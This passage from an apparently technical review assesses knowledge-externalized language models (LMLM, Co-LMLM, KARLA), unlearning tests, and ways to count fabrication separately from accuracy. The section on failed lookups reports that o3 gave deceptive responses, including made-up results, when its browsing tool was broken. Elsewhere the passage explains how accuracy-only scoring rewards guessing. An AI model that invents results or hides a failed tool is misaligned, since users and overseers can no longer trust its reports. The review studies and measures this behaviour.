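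Crespin and colleagues' comparison with LMLM also has mismatched model sizes. They list scores of 52.0% on PopQA and 23.9% on FActScore for a 382-million-parameter LMLM, but Zhao and colleagues report those scores for the 355-million-parameter model. The 382-million-parameter model scored 50.8% and 31.9%, which Crespin and colleagues list under a 774-million-parameter model. KARLA still scores well above both LMLM models, but it starts from a much more extensively trained network and uses a different knowledge base.

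### How much ordinary retrieval can explain

If ordinary models gain a lot from retrieval, comparing against ordinary models without it will make externalization look better than it is. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured that gain in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained ordinary models of six sizes, from 30 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 100 billion tokens from DCLM, a public collection of web text. They then added document stores of different sizes, up to 20 tokens per model parameter. Some stores held documents the model had never seen, and others held documents from its training text. For each question, the software retrieved five passages and put them in the prompt.

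The main measure was the perplexity of the correct answer. In the median case, a store with one token per parameter gave 91% of the largest gain observed. For a model with 1 billion parameters, this means a store of 1 billion tokens gave nearly all the benefit, and expanding it to 20 billion added little.

This result probably doesn't hold for obscure facts. Most of the nine tests covered science, common sense or reasoning, where many different passages can help. Answering a question about Matija Radović's basketball season requires one particular page, which a small store is unlikely to contain. On SimpleQA, the study's closest test to this kind of question, the share of exactly correct answers hardly changed with any set-up.

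The second finding matters more for judging externalization. For the models with at least 728 million parameters, stores of text that the model had already trained on gave 72 to 92% of the gain that stores of unseen text gave. Most of the benefit therefore came from having the text available while answering, even when it wasn't new to the model. Feldman and colleagues built Co-LMLM's default store from training text so that it would hold no information unavailable to the ordinary models. That precaution is sensible, but it doesn't make a closed-book comparison fair, because an ordinary model can also gain a lot from access to its own training text while answering.

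### When better predictions don't mean better answers

Singh and colleagues also asked which models gain most from retrieval, and the answer depended on the measure. They fitted this formula to their results:

gain = C · N^(−δ) · (D/N)^(−ζ) · log(1 + ηR)

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *R* the number of tokens in the store, each in suitable units. The other letters are constants fitted separately for each test. Smaller models gain more if δ is positive, and models with less training text per parameter gain more if ζ is positive.

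On ARC Easy, a test of school science, ζ was 0.10 when the gain from retrieval was measured by the perplexity of the correct answer, so ten times as much training text per parameter divided the gain by 10^0.10, or about 1.3. When the gain was measured by the share of wrong answers, ζ was −0.47, and the same change made the gain about three times larger. The direction reversed in this way on five of the six multiple-choice tests, for both training text and model size.

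Singh and colleagues found that smaller and less-trained models gained more from retrieval in the probability of the correct answer, while larger and better-trained models gained more in accuracy. This reversal is possible because a retrieved passage can also make wrong answers more likely. Suppose a passage about planets raises the probability of the right answer, "Mars", from 1% to 5%, and of a wrong answer, "Venus", from 2% to 8%. The model still picks "Venus", even though the right answer is five times as likely as before.

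Lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that an externalized model answers more questions correctly. LMLM lowered perplexity from 7.7 to 6.3 at 382 million parameters, and Co-LMLM lowered it from 14.0 to 10.5 at 360 million on a different set of articles. In both measurements, the software placed lookups where the annotator had marked a fact, which gave the model a cue that a fact came next. Feldman and colleagues also calculated a stricter perplexity that counts how well Co-LMLM predicts the lookup marker, and Co-LMLM's was still lower. The improvement in prediction is real, but we need the accuracy tests to judge whether it leads to better answers.

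### Counting the computation

The search model that Singh and colleagues used has 8 billion parameters, far more than any of the models it served. They estimate computation using the common rules that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token and running a model over existing text takes about two. By these rules, preparing the largest store for the 30-million-parameter model took almost 12 times as much computation as training the model. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it took about a quarter as much as training.

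The same rules give a rough estimate of the computation used for LMLM. Its annotator has 8 billion parameters and processed about 3 billion tokens, which takes around 4.8 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training the 382-million-parameter model for eight passes over that text takes around 5.5 × 10¹⁹. Annotation therefore nearly doubled the total computation, and the matched model received no extra computation to compensate. A developer can reuse the annotated text for other models, so the extra computation per model falls with each one.

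Retrieval also adds work to every question. In Singh and colleagues' set-up, five passages of 900 tokens could fill the model's entire input. LMLM and Co-LMLM insert only short facts, an advantage over RAG that the accuracy scores don't reflect.

### Language skills and larger models

Zhao and colleagues checked whether externalization makes a model worse at language, using five multiple-choice tests of common sense and elementary science. At 382 million parameters, LMLM averaged 37.8% and the standard model 37.7%, while random guessing would give 30.7%. Both models scored only about seven points above guessing, so they had little skill to lose, and the near-tie is weak evidence that externalization does no harm. Zhao and colleagues also caution that using such small models limits what the tests can show.

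Feldman and colleagues' web-trained models are more informative because they scored well above chance. Co-LMLM averaged 55.1% and its matched model 55.0%, with small gains on some tests and small losses on others. In the pair trained only on Wikipedia, Co-LMLM scored slightly lower, at 40.6% against 41.8%.

These results suggest that externalization does little harm to language skills. Zhao and colleagues argue that a network that memorizes fewer facts can devote more of its capacity to language and reasoning. If so, externalized models should beat their matched models on these tests, but so far the two score about the same. Tests of harder reasoning might show a difference, but models this small would probably fail them with or without externalization.

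Crespin and colleagues report no such tests for KARLA, but they measured how well it predicts paragraphs with the lookups removed. It did worse than the matched model fine-tuned on plain paragraphs. At 8 billion parameters, KARLA's perplexity was 7.06 and the matched model's was 5.77. They interpret this as a result of KARLA specializing in text with lookups.

The biggest gap in the evidence is the lack of tests on larger models, since every LMLM and Co-LMLM has fewer than 400 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues write that their largest model matches the factual precision of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and on biographies it scores 31.9%, close to Llama 2's 34.0%. But Llama 2 had no store to look facts up in, so this doesn't show how the two would compare if it did.

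The few results at different sizes suggest that the advantage over a closed-book model shrinks as models grow. From 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, KARLA's PopQA score rose by only 2 points, while the untuned model's rose by 11. When trained on Wikipedia alone, Co-LMLM scored 47.3% on PopQA with 135 million parameters and 46.5% with 360 million. The store and the search seem to limit these scores more than network size does. This is useful for anyone who wants a small model, but it gives little reason to expect similar gains for a large one that already contains many of the facts and can use RAG for the rest.

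## Checking whether the facts have left the weights

A model can answer well with a store and still hold many of the same facts in its weights. This matters a great deal to a company that has to delete a customer's private details, or to an auditor who wants to treat the store as a full list of the facts the model can state, though it matters little to someone who only wants correct answers. The quickest but least conclusive check is to disconnect the model from its store and ask the questions again.

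### Blocking the lookup

Feldman and colleagues made lookups practically impossible for Co-LMLM by subtracting 100 from the scores that determine the probabilities of its lookup markers, and then repeated their tests. The table shows the results, as percentages, for the 360-million-parameter model trained on web text.

| Test | With lookups | Lookups blocked | Ordinary matched model |
|---|---|---|---|
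| TriviaQA | 36.9 | 9.2 | 18.6 |
| PopQA | 50.6 | 17.3 | 18.9 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 21.7 | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| T-REx | 54.5 | 33.3 | 50.5 |
| FActScore | 33.3 | 16.2 | 11.9 |

Feldman and colleagues conclude that Co-LMLM "genuinely shifts factual knowledge" from the weights to the store. The drop from the first column to the second can't establish that, because it measures only how much the answers depend on lookups. In Co-LMLM's training text, a lookup marker came before nearly every date of birth, so the network had almost no training in stating one without it. When the software blocks the marker, the model has to continue with a token it would otherwise have rated unlikely, and it may fail to state a fact that is in the weights. Engram's switch-off test has the same weakness.

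Comparing the second column with the third is more informative, because the ordinary model learned from the same text and shows how much a network of this size memorizes when nothing discourages memorization. On TriviaQA, Co-LMLM without lookups scores half as high as the ordinary model, which is reasonable evidence that it memorized less. But it still answers 9.2% of the 17,944 questions correctly, or about 1,650, and trivia answers are hard to guess. Some of these answers are common knowledge the model was meant to memorize, and others may be facts the annotators missed.

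PopQA is much less informative. The scores of 17.3% and 18.9% are within the margin of error, but this is weak evidence that Co-LMLM memorized as much as the ordinary model. Neither model probably memorized many of these facts, and both scores come largely from guessing. PopQA asks questions such as which sport a person plays or which country a place is in, and the name often gives a hint. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-2 scored 18.5% on PopQA with both 124 million and 774 million parameters, which also suggests that small models get most of their points without recalling facts. If the ordinary model memorized few of the answers, the test can't show that externalization kept them out of Co-LMLM's weights. SimpleQA Verified has the same problem, since scores of 0.5% and 1.3% are only 5 and 13 correct answers.

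On T-REx, the blocked model keeps two-thirds of the ordinary model's score. Guessing helps here too, since a fluent model could complete the item "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian" with the correct word, "actor", without any information about Sahni. The score without lookups rises from 21.7% for the smallest Co-LMLM to 27.4% for a larger one and 33.3% for the one that also trained on web text. Larger networks with more training text are better at guessing, but they also store more facts, and T-REx can't separate the two.

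Oddly, Co-LMLM without its store wrote more accurate biographies than the ordinary model, as measured by FActScore. The gap is even larger for the two models trained only on Wikipedia, at 18.0% against 10.4% and 18.7% against 10.0%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A more plausible one is that a model that can't look up a date or a club makes vaguer statements, and Wikipedia supports "he was a professional footballer" more often than a specific year. The network may instead have memorized more biographical facts, but its lower scores on TriviaQA and T-REx count against that. Counting the claims in each biography and sorting them by how specific they are would help show which explanation is right.

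Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on LMLM. They write that its precision often fell below that of the ordinary model when they disabled the database. This happened for all four of their models on T-REx (38.5% against 52.0% at 382 million parameters), but for only two on FActScore.

The same kind of test shows that KARLA's weights still hold facts. When Crespin and colleagues made every lookup fail, KARLA's PopQA scores stayed within 1.4 points of the untuned Qwen 3 model's at each of the four sizes. Because KARLA was trained on failed lookups, this test measures what the weights hold more fairly than blocking Co-LMLM's markers does. An operator who deletes a fact from KARLA's knowledge base may therefore leave another copy in the weights. Crespin and colleagues don't aim to remove knowledge from the network, and their altered-facts test checks whether the knowledge base overrides the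 weights.

### Deleting entries and testing for forgetting

Researchers call the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model unlearning. A standard benchmark for it is TOFU, which Pratyush Maini and colleagues introduced in 2024. It contains 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, 20 for each author. No model has met these authors before, so researchers control exactly what a model learns about them. In the version that both Cornell teams used, the test works as follows:

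1. Train a model on all 200 authors.
2. Train another model, the retain model, on only 190 of them.
3. Make the first model forget the remaining ten authors.
4. Compare how the two models respond to the 200 questions about those ten.

The retain model shows how a model behaves if it never learned the facts. This is a better standard than a score of zero, because a model can guess some answers correctly about a writer who was not in its training data.

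For each question, software calculates a truth ratio, which compares the probability that the model assigns to a correct answer with the probabilities it assigns to wrong ones. This gives 200 ratios per model. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then finds the point where the two sets differ most. If 60% of one model's ratios lie below a certain value and 50% of the other's do, the gap *D* at that value is 0.10. With *n* ratios in each set, the p-value is approximately

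p ≈ 2 · exp(−n · D²)

The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if the two models behaved alike. A model passes if its p-value is above 0.05. With 200 questions, a gap of 0.10 gives a p-value of 2 · exp(−2), or 0.27, so the model passes easily. It would fail only if the gap exceeded about 0.135.

Passing the test therefore does not prove that the facts were removed. Traces of one fact in ten could remain undetected. The test also covers only how the model rates the answers to these particular questions, so a method that suppresses the answers can pass while the facts stay in the weights.

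Zhao and colleagues compared LMLM with published results for several unlearning methods. The utility score runs from 0 to 1 and averages the quality of answers about the retained authors, real authors and general facts.

| Model | Utility | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 0.60 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Retain model | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
| NPO | 0.45 | 0.14 |
| LMLM based on Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 0.55 | 0.31 |
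| LMLM trained from scratch, 382 million parameters | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Gradient ascent runs training in reverse, making the answers about the ten authors less and less likely. It ruined the model, which then failed the test because it didn't behave like the retain model. Negative preference optimization (NPO) also lowers the probability of those answers, but its updates shrink as the probability falls. For LMLM, Zhao and colleagues deleted the ten authors' entries from the database.

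Both LMLMs and NPO passed. By the formula above, NPO's p-value corresponds to a gap of about 12 percentage points and the larger LMLM's to about 10, so the test doesn't show that deletion removes facts more thoroughly than NPO does. The p-values are also not strictly comparable, because the software leaves out the returned values when it calculates the probability of an LMLM's answer. Zhao and colleagues caution against comparing such scores with those of ordinary models.

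The advantage of deleting entries over NPO is that it does less damage. NPO reduced utility from 0.60 to 0.45 and made answers about the retained authors worse, while deleting entries left LMLM's utility unchanged. LMLM's utility is low because the model has only 382 million parameters, not because of the deletion. Feldman and colleagues found the same pattern with Co-LMLM, which passed after they deleted the entries, with no further training and no loss of utility. They also ran NPO five times on a SmolLM2 model of the same size, and that model lost utility.

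TOFU is close to a best case for these models, though. Its fictional authors appear nowhere else in the training text, and for LMLM, GPT-4o annotated all the answers. Zhao and colleagues also assumed that the database contained all the relevant facts. A real fact can still reach the weights through a mention that the annotation missed or a hint in another sentence. Removing Napoleon's date of birth from Co-LMLM would also require finding every copy of it among some 240 million entries.

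Zhao and colleagues built the larger LMLM in the table from a finished Llama 3.2 model rather than training it from scratch. They used annotated Wikipedia text to teach it to make lookups, then trained it on the annotated TOFU answers. Its result shows that the mask can keep newly taught facts out of the weights. The result doesn't cover the facts that Llama 3.2 had already memorized, which deleting database entries can't remove.

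### Looking for facts that no longer come out

Stronger tests look for facts that the model holds but doesn't state when asked in the usual way.

Reading the model's probabilities instead of its answers can reveal a fact that has a fairly high probability, but not one high enough for the model to write it down. Zhao and colleagues did something similar when they tracked the loss on masked facts about TOFU's invented authors, and that loss stayed high. The loss on names, relations and ordinary text was about the same as with normal training, so the model had learned the surrounding text about as well without learning the values. But they measured the loss on facts only where a returned value would go, and the mask had kept the model from practising that prediction. A fact learned from another sentence might not show up there.

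Rephrasing a question can reveal knowledge that the original wording misses. A model that can't complete "Napoleon was born on" might still answer "Which French emperor was born in 1769?" Multiple choice is even more sensitive, because recognizing an answer is easier than producing it. With four equally plausible dates, guessing gives 25%. Over 1,000 questions the margin of error is about 2.7 points, so a score of 30% would be a sign that some knowledge remains in the weights. The blocked-lookup tests are a rough version of rephrasing, since they use questions, unfinished statements and biographies, but they don't ask about the same fact in several ways.

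A probe looks for facts in the model's hidden states rather than in its answers. Researchers record the hidden states that the network computes while reading names, train a small classifier to predict a fact from them, such as each person's decade of birth, and test it on people it has not seen. If it does better than a classifier given only the spelling of the name, the network must be adding information of its own. This comparison is essential because names go in and out of fashion, so spelling alone can hint at a birth decade. For Co-LMLM, the hidden state at the lookup marker would be a good place to start, since training matches it with a written question and about 2% of those questions leak a fact. A probe can show that the information is there, but not that the model would ever use it.

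Brief retraining is probably the most convincing of these tests. Co-LMLM scored 9.2% on TriviaQA with lookups blocked. A researcher could briefly train the model to answer a few hundred trivia questions without lookups, then ask it thousands of unrelated ones. The practice questions don't contain the answers to the others, so a rise to 18% would mean that many facts were already in the weights and that the model had lacked practice at stating them. The ordinary matched model should get the same retraining, because some of the gain could come from learning the question format. Another version measures how quickly a model relearns the deleted facts, compared with a model that never saw them.

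Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, whose work Zhao and colleagues cite, applied this kind of test to ordinary models after unlearning. Retraining on some of the unlearned facts restored most of the accuracy on the others, so the unlearning methods had mostly hidden the facts. Externalized models might do better, because masking prevents much of the memorization. But the main results for LMLM, Co-LMLM and KARLA include neither probes nor retraining tests. Zhao and colleagues write that benchmarks for finding leftover knowledge are still underexplored. Both Cornell teams have released their models, which are small enough for a university lab to run these tests.

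### Keeping memorized text in removable neurons

A different approach leaves memorized material inside the network but collects it in neurons that an engineer can switch off. Ghosal and colleagues call these neurons memorization sinks. Each training document has an identifier that determines which small share of the sinks is active while the network processes that document. Neurons that are not sinks are active for every document.

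Suppose a story appears 128 times in the training text. Between repetitions, training on thousands of other documents adjusts the shared neurons and partly overwrites what they stored of the story's exact wording. The story's own sinks are switched off for most of those documents, so the sinks retain that wording. Over time the wording collects in the sinks, and switching them off after training should remove it.

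In tests on simple stories, this worked at a range of model sizes. The loss on repeated stories stayed high, whereas it fell to nearly zero in a normally trained model. The method failed when each document activated too large a share of the sinks, probably because other documents then overwrote them too. It was also less effective when 50% noise in the identifiers caused repetitions of the same story to often activate different sinks.

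Switching off the sinks is a fairer ablation than blocking Co-LMLM's lookups, because the network was trained with most sinks off for any given document. A high loss after switching them off is therefore better evidence that the remaining weights don't hold the text.

Unlike a repeated story, a fact such as Napoleon's date of birth occurs in many differently worded documents. Each document has its own identifier, but the shared neurons are trained on the fact every time. They would probably learn it, for much the same reason that inconsistent identifiers weaken the method. Sinks suit passages that a model memorizes, such as a copyrighted article that appears many times, better than facts that many sources repeat. Feldman and colleagues also point out that the method keeps the knowledge within the model, where an engineer can remove it but can't look up what it contains.

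The same three researchers followed this work with *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026). Feldman and colleagues describe both papers as separating knowledge during pre-training rather than externalizing it. The retraining test suits such models especially well. If the removable part held the only copy of a text, the rest of the network should need as many repetitions to learn that text as a network that had never seen it.

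## Measuring fabrication separately from accuracy

A model can still make up an answer after the relevant fact has been removed from its weights. An accuracy score treats wrong answers and abstentions alike as failures, so researchers have to count the two separately to find out whether an external store reduces fabrication.

### Three counts and the rates built from them

Suppose a model faces *N* questions, answers *C* of them correctly and *W* wrongly, and declines the remaining *D*. Researchers combine these counts in several ways:

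| Measure | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | C / N | How often a user gets the right answer |
| Wrong-answer rate | W / N | How often a user gets a wrong answer |
| Abstention rate | D / N | How often a user gets no answer |
| Error rate among answers | W / (C + W) | How risky it is to trust an answer |
| Fabrication rate when not correct | W / (W + D) | How often the model answers wrongly when it could have declined |
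| Net score | (C − W) / N | Right answers minus wrong ones |

OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, answered 24% of the questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The table adds two models from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the technical report released with GPT-5. All four models answered without web access. Figures are percentages except the net score, which is in points.

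| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Errors among answers | Fabrication when not correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 | 76 | 99 | −51 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 | 54 | 33 | −4 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11 | 31 | 58 | 74 | 35 | −20 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55 | 40 | 5 | 42 | 89 | +15 |

The o4-mini model is slightly more accurate than its successor but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. It attempts 51 more questions in every 100 and gets only two more right. If the two models have about the same knowledge, about one in 25 of those extra guesses is correct.

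No single rate is enough to judge a model. The smallest of the four models, gpt-5-thinking-nano, gives fewer wrong answers than gpt-5-thinking, but only because it declines most questions. When it answers, it is wrong 74% of the time. gpt-5-thinking gives the most reliable answers of the four, yet its fabrication rate is 89% on the questions it doesn't get right. Because the fabrication rate covers only those questions, a model that gets most questions right can have a high rate and still rarely mislead anyone.

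Researchers use "hallucination rate" for more than one of these measures. OpenAI and *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) use it for the share of all questions answered wrongly. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of healthcare assistants with an external memory, uses it for wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly. For gpt-5-thinking, the same responses give a rate of 40% under the first definition and 89% under the second. *MedMemoryBench* also detects refusals by searching for common phrases, so it counts an unusually worded refusal as a fabrication.

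Models can rank very differently depending on whether a test measures accuracy or fabrication. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy of all the models tested on AA-Omniscience but ranked 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it didn't know the right one. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two older models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each described 38.8% of their subjects correctly, but Llama fabricated 30.0% of its responses and Gemma 58.7%, because Llama declined far more often. A model that declined every question would never fabricate, but it would be useless. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half the questions on KGHaluBench.

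### Why accuracy-only scoring rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that models keep guessing partly because tests reward it. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. If a model has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and declining earns none. Even a random guess at somebody's birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, has a higher average score than "I don't know". Developers who use such scores to compare versions of a model will tend to choose the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit at most.

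Their remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers and to state the penalty in the instructions. If a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds *t*. A threshold of 0.5 means a penalty of one point, which is the rule that Artificial Analysis uses for AA-Omniscience. A threshold of 0.9 means a penalty of nine points. (At 0.75 the penalty is three points, although the paper prints two.)

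Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proof is trivial. It shows what a model should do to maximize its score, but it doesn't explain why any particular model guesses. Models do respond to stated rules, though. They almost stopped declining to answer when Epoch AI told them that wrong answers carried no penalty.

Kalai and colleagues also argue that pre-training produces errors before any test rewards them. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, that a model can't work out from a pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the pre-trained model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This result assumes that the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that its confidence matches how often it is right. They add that a program would never hallucinate if it used only a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and responded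 "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program is essentially an external store with a strict rule for abstaining.

A store without such a rule doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues point out that accuracy-only scoring still rewards a model with RAG for guessing when its search finds nothing convincing.

For LMLM and Co-LMLM, the argument applies more to the designers than to the networks. Neither Cornell team trained its network to score well on tests, but the designers decide what happens after a failed lookup, and letting the network guess can never give a lower accuracy score than having it decline. Their choices are consistent with this incentive. Feldman and colleagues let Co-LMLM guess on all their factual tests, and Zhao and colleagues let LMLM guess on the fill-in-the-blank test. A more innocent explanation is that a network not trained to follow instructions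 has no ready way to decline.

### What Co-LMLM's scores leave out

Co-LMLM answered 21.7% of SimpleQA Verified questions correctly, and the other 78.3% were some mixture of wrong answers and non-answers. The grader's labels would have shown how many there were of each, but Feldman and colleagues report only the share correct. The two small OpenAI models both had accuracy in the low twenties, yet one answered 75% of the questions wrongly and the other 26%.

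Co-LMLM is probably closer to o4-mini, because it guesses when no entry matches. A grader could still reasonably mark some of its responses as not attempted, such as the one about *Mary's Ankle*, which never named a screenwriter.

The biography test is more informative about fabrication. The three Co-LMLM models scored between 33.3% and 35.0% on FActScore, so Wikipedia did not support about two-thirds of their claims. The ordinary model matched to the web-trained Co-LMLM scored 11.9%, so 88% of its claims lacked support. Externalization nearly tripled the share of supported claims, to 33.3%, but reduced the share of unsupported ones only from 88% to 67%, or by about a quarter. The second comparison is the relevant one for how much the model makes up. Some unsupported claims may be true, because Wikipedia leaves out many true details, but a reader could not rely on a biography with two unsupported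 claims for every supported one.

### Turning a failed lookup into "I don't know"

Storing facts outside the weights should in principle make abstention easier. An ordinary model has to estimate its own confidence, whereas a lookup produces a similarity score that software can check. OpenAI's blog post makes a related point about small models. A model with no ability in Māori can decline a question in that language, but one with limited ability has to estimate whether it can answer correctly. A network with few facts in its weights is closer to the first case, provided that it declines whenever the store has no answer.

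Training these models to abstain would require only a small change. Co-LMLM's software could insert a phrase such as "no entry found" when no entry is similar enough to the query, and the designers could train the network to follow that phrase with "I don't know". KARLA already has a failure token, but in its training text the missing fact follows the token. Replacing those facts with an admission of ignorance would teach the model to abstain.

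Declining to answer after every failed lookup would lose almost no correct answers on SimpleQA Verified, where Co-LMLM gets almost nothing right with lookups blocked. It could lose several points on TriviaQA, because the network's parameters store more of those answers.

Such a rule would also miss many errors. Feldman and colleagues examined a random sample of 100 PopQA questions, of which Co-LMLM got 45 wrong:

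- In 12 cases, the model never looked up the fact that the question asked for, so there was no failed lookup to detect.
- In 32 cases, it made a lookup at the right point, but nothing it retrieved contained the answer. The rule would catch these only if the similarity was below the threshold.
- In one case, it retrieved the answer but failed to state it.

When asked who directed the film *The Photo*, for example, Co-LMLM retrieved and repeated the name of a cinematographer, Philip Tannura, instead of the director, Hossein Shahabi. A higher threshold would turn some of these errors into abstentions but would also discard some correct entries. Researchers could measure this trade-off by raising the threshold in steps and recording how many questions the model answers at each step and how many of those answers are wrong. The main results for LMLM, Co-LMLM and KARLA include no such test, so it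 is still unclear whether a failed lookup can reliably trigger abstention in these models.

The closest tests involve ordinary models. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tests whether older OpenAI models decline to answer when evidence is missing or inadequate. Instructions alone stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should have abstained, but both models then declined 10% of the questions they could have answered.

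For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI disabled the models' web browsing tool or made it return error codes, then counted deceptive responses, such as made-up results. The rate of deceptive responses was 61% for o3 and 11% for gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI had trained gpt-5-thinking on tasks with broken tools and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The two models differ in other ways, but a drop this large suggests that a model can learn to admit a failed lookup. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simpler test, in which a task needs a search tool that is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra failed to mention the missing tool one-tenth as often as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did.

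A failed search is easy to recognize when a broken tool returns an error message. But a working store that lacks a fact may return something similar instead, as it did for *The Photo*.

### The same model with and without search

Web search is also an external store. Comparing a model with search on and off is cleaner than most comparisons of externalized models, because the weights stay the same.

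For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI used prompts from FActScore and from LongFact, which asks for detailed answers about either broad concepts or specific objects, such as people and places. OpenAI's o3 model listed the factual claims in each response, then used a web browser to check them in batches of ten. The table gives the percentage of claims with errors, taken from OpenAI's bar charts, first with search off and then with search on:

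| Model | LongFact, concepts | LongFact, objects | FActScore, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1 → 0.7 | 1.4 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9 → 0.6 | 1.8 → 0.8 | 3.7 → 1.0 |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9 → 0.9 | 3.1 → 1.9 | 7.8 → 2.1 |
| o3 | 5.9 → 4.5 | 7.9 → 5.1 | 24.2 → 5.7 |
| o4-mini | 2.3 → 3.1 | 9.6 → 4.1 | 37.7 → 5.1 |

Search helped most with biographies, where it removed between 73% and 86% of the errors. OpenAI found errors in more than a third of the biographical claims that o4-mini made without search. Biographies consist largely of names and dates, which models store badly but can easily look up.

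Search helped much less on broad concepts because these models already made few errors about them. OpenAI found that gpt-5-thinking-nano's error rate stayed the same with search on, while o4-mini's rose from 2.3% to 3.1%. The increase could be chance, or o4-mini may have picked up errors from the pages it read.

On biographies, gpt-5-thinking without search had a lower error rate than o3 and o4-mini with search. Better training can evidently prevent as much fabrication as adding an external store, at least for people well known enough to appear in such tests.

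These error rates don't show how many claims each model made, so a model could improve its rate by writing less. The grader also searches the web, so if a model copies a mistake from a popular page, the grader may find the same page and accept the claim. And the rates aren't comparable with Co-LMLM's FActScore results, because OpenAI counted claims that o3 judged to be wrong, while Feldman and colleagues counted claims that Wikipedia supported.

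OpenAI's test on prompts typical of real ChatGPT conversations does count the claims. With browsing on, OpenAI found errors in 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims and 12.7% of o3's. The average number of correct claims per response was 7.2 for gpt-5-thinking and 7.7 for o3, so the improvement didn't come mainly from shorter answers. Still, 4.8% of gpt-5-thinking's responses contained at least one major error. A different model graded the claims, and people who checked its work agreed with it on 75% of them. After reviewing the disagreements, OpenAI concluded that the grader tended to find errors that the people had missed.

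The system card for GPT-6 Astra doesn't repeat the comparison with search on and off. Its hallucination test uses conversations in which users had reported factual errors, and OpenAI writes that Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. The test can't show how much of that improvement came from search and how much from the weights. Two Stanford researchers quoted in Fortune (2026), Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, pointed out that the card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

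Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model abstained less often on closed-book questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. Its net score was slightly lower, though an accuracy score alone would have shown an improvement.

### Facts that a model stores but can't recall

A store is the obvious remedy if models fabricate because they lack facts, but sometimes the fact is in the weights and the model fails to produce it. Researchers from Google Research and the Technion tried to separate these two causes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026). They built a test of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and ran it on 13 models.

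In this study, a fact counts as encoded if the model, given the original article up to the point where the fact appears, can either complete the sentence with the fact or answer a question about it placed there. A fact counts as known only if the model can answer four questions about it without the article. Two are direct ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two are reversed ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). The model answers each question eight times, and more than half of the gradable answers have to be correct.

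Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. When they answered without reasoning first, they failed to recall 26 to 34% of them. With reasoning, this fell to 11 or 12%. Models designed to reason recovered 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded.

Most of these failures were fabrications rather than abstentions. The prompts asked for only a short answer, and fewer than 5% of responses were refusals or otherwise impossible to grade as right or wrong.

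Gemini 3 Pro encoded obscure facts almost as often as popular ones but recalled them much less often. It had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. It directly recalled 84.6% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the obscure pages. Reasoning raised recall by 11.3 percentage points for the popular pages and 20.1 points for the obscure ones.

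The definitions make the gap between storing and recalling look larger than it might under other definitions. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds at either of two tasks, both of which provide about 100 words of helpful context, but the model "knows" the fact only if it answers all four questions correctly. Reversed questions are also harder for most models. Still, the gap is too large and too regular to come only from the definitions. Models could often pick the right answer to a reversed question from multiple choices when they couldn't produce it themselves, which suggests that they had stored the information.

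Calderon and colleagues conclude that large models would gain more from better use of the facts they already hold than from more storage. Dickson (2026) quotes Calderon in *Frontier models can recover up to 65% of facts* as saying that larger models and more data are both expensive, and that neither helps if the facts are already encoded. Reasoning before answering is one remedy, and further training in recall might be another. But the study didn't compare reasoning with lookup, so it doesn't show which prevents more errors. The study also took its facts from Wikipedia, and models may have encoded far fewer from a company's files or a specialist journal.

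Reasoning can't supply a fact that is missing from the weights. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) gives a lower limit on wrong answers when a model has only extra computation to rely on:

wrong-answer rate ≥ answer rate − (I + 1) / log₂ m

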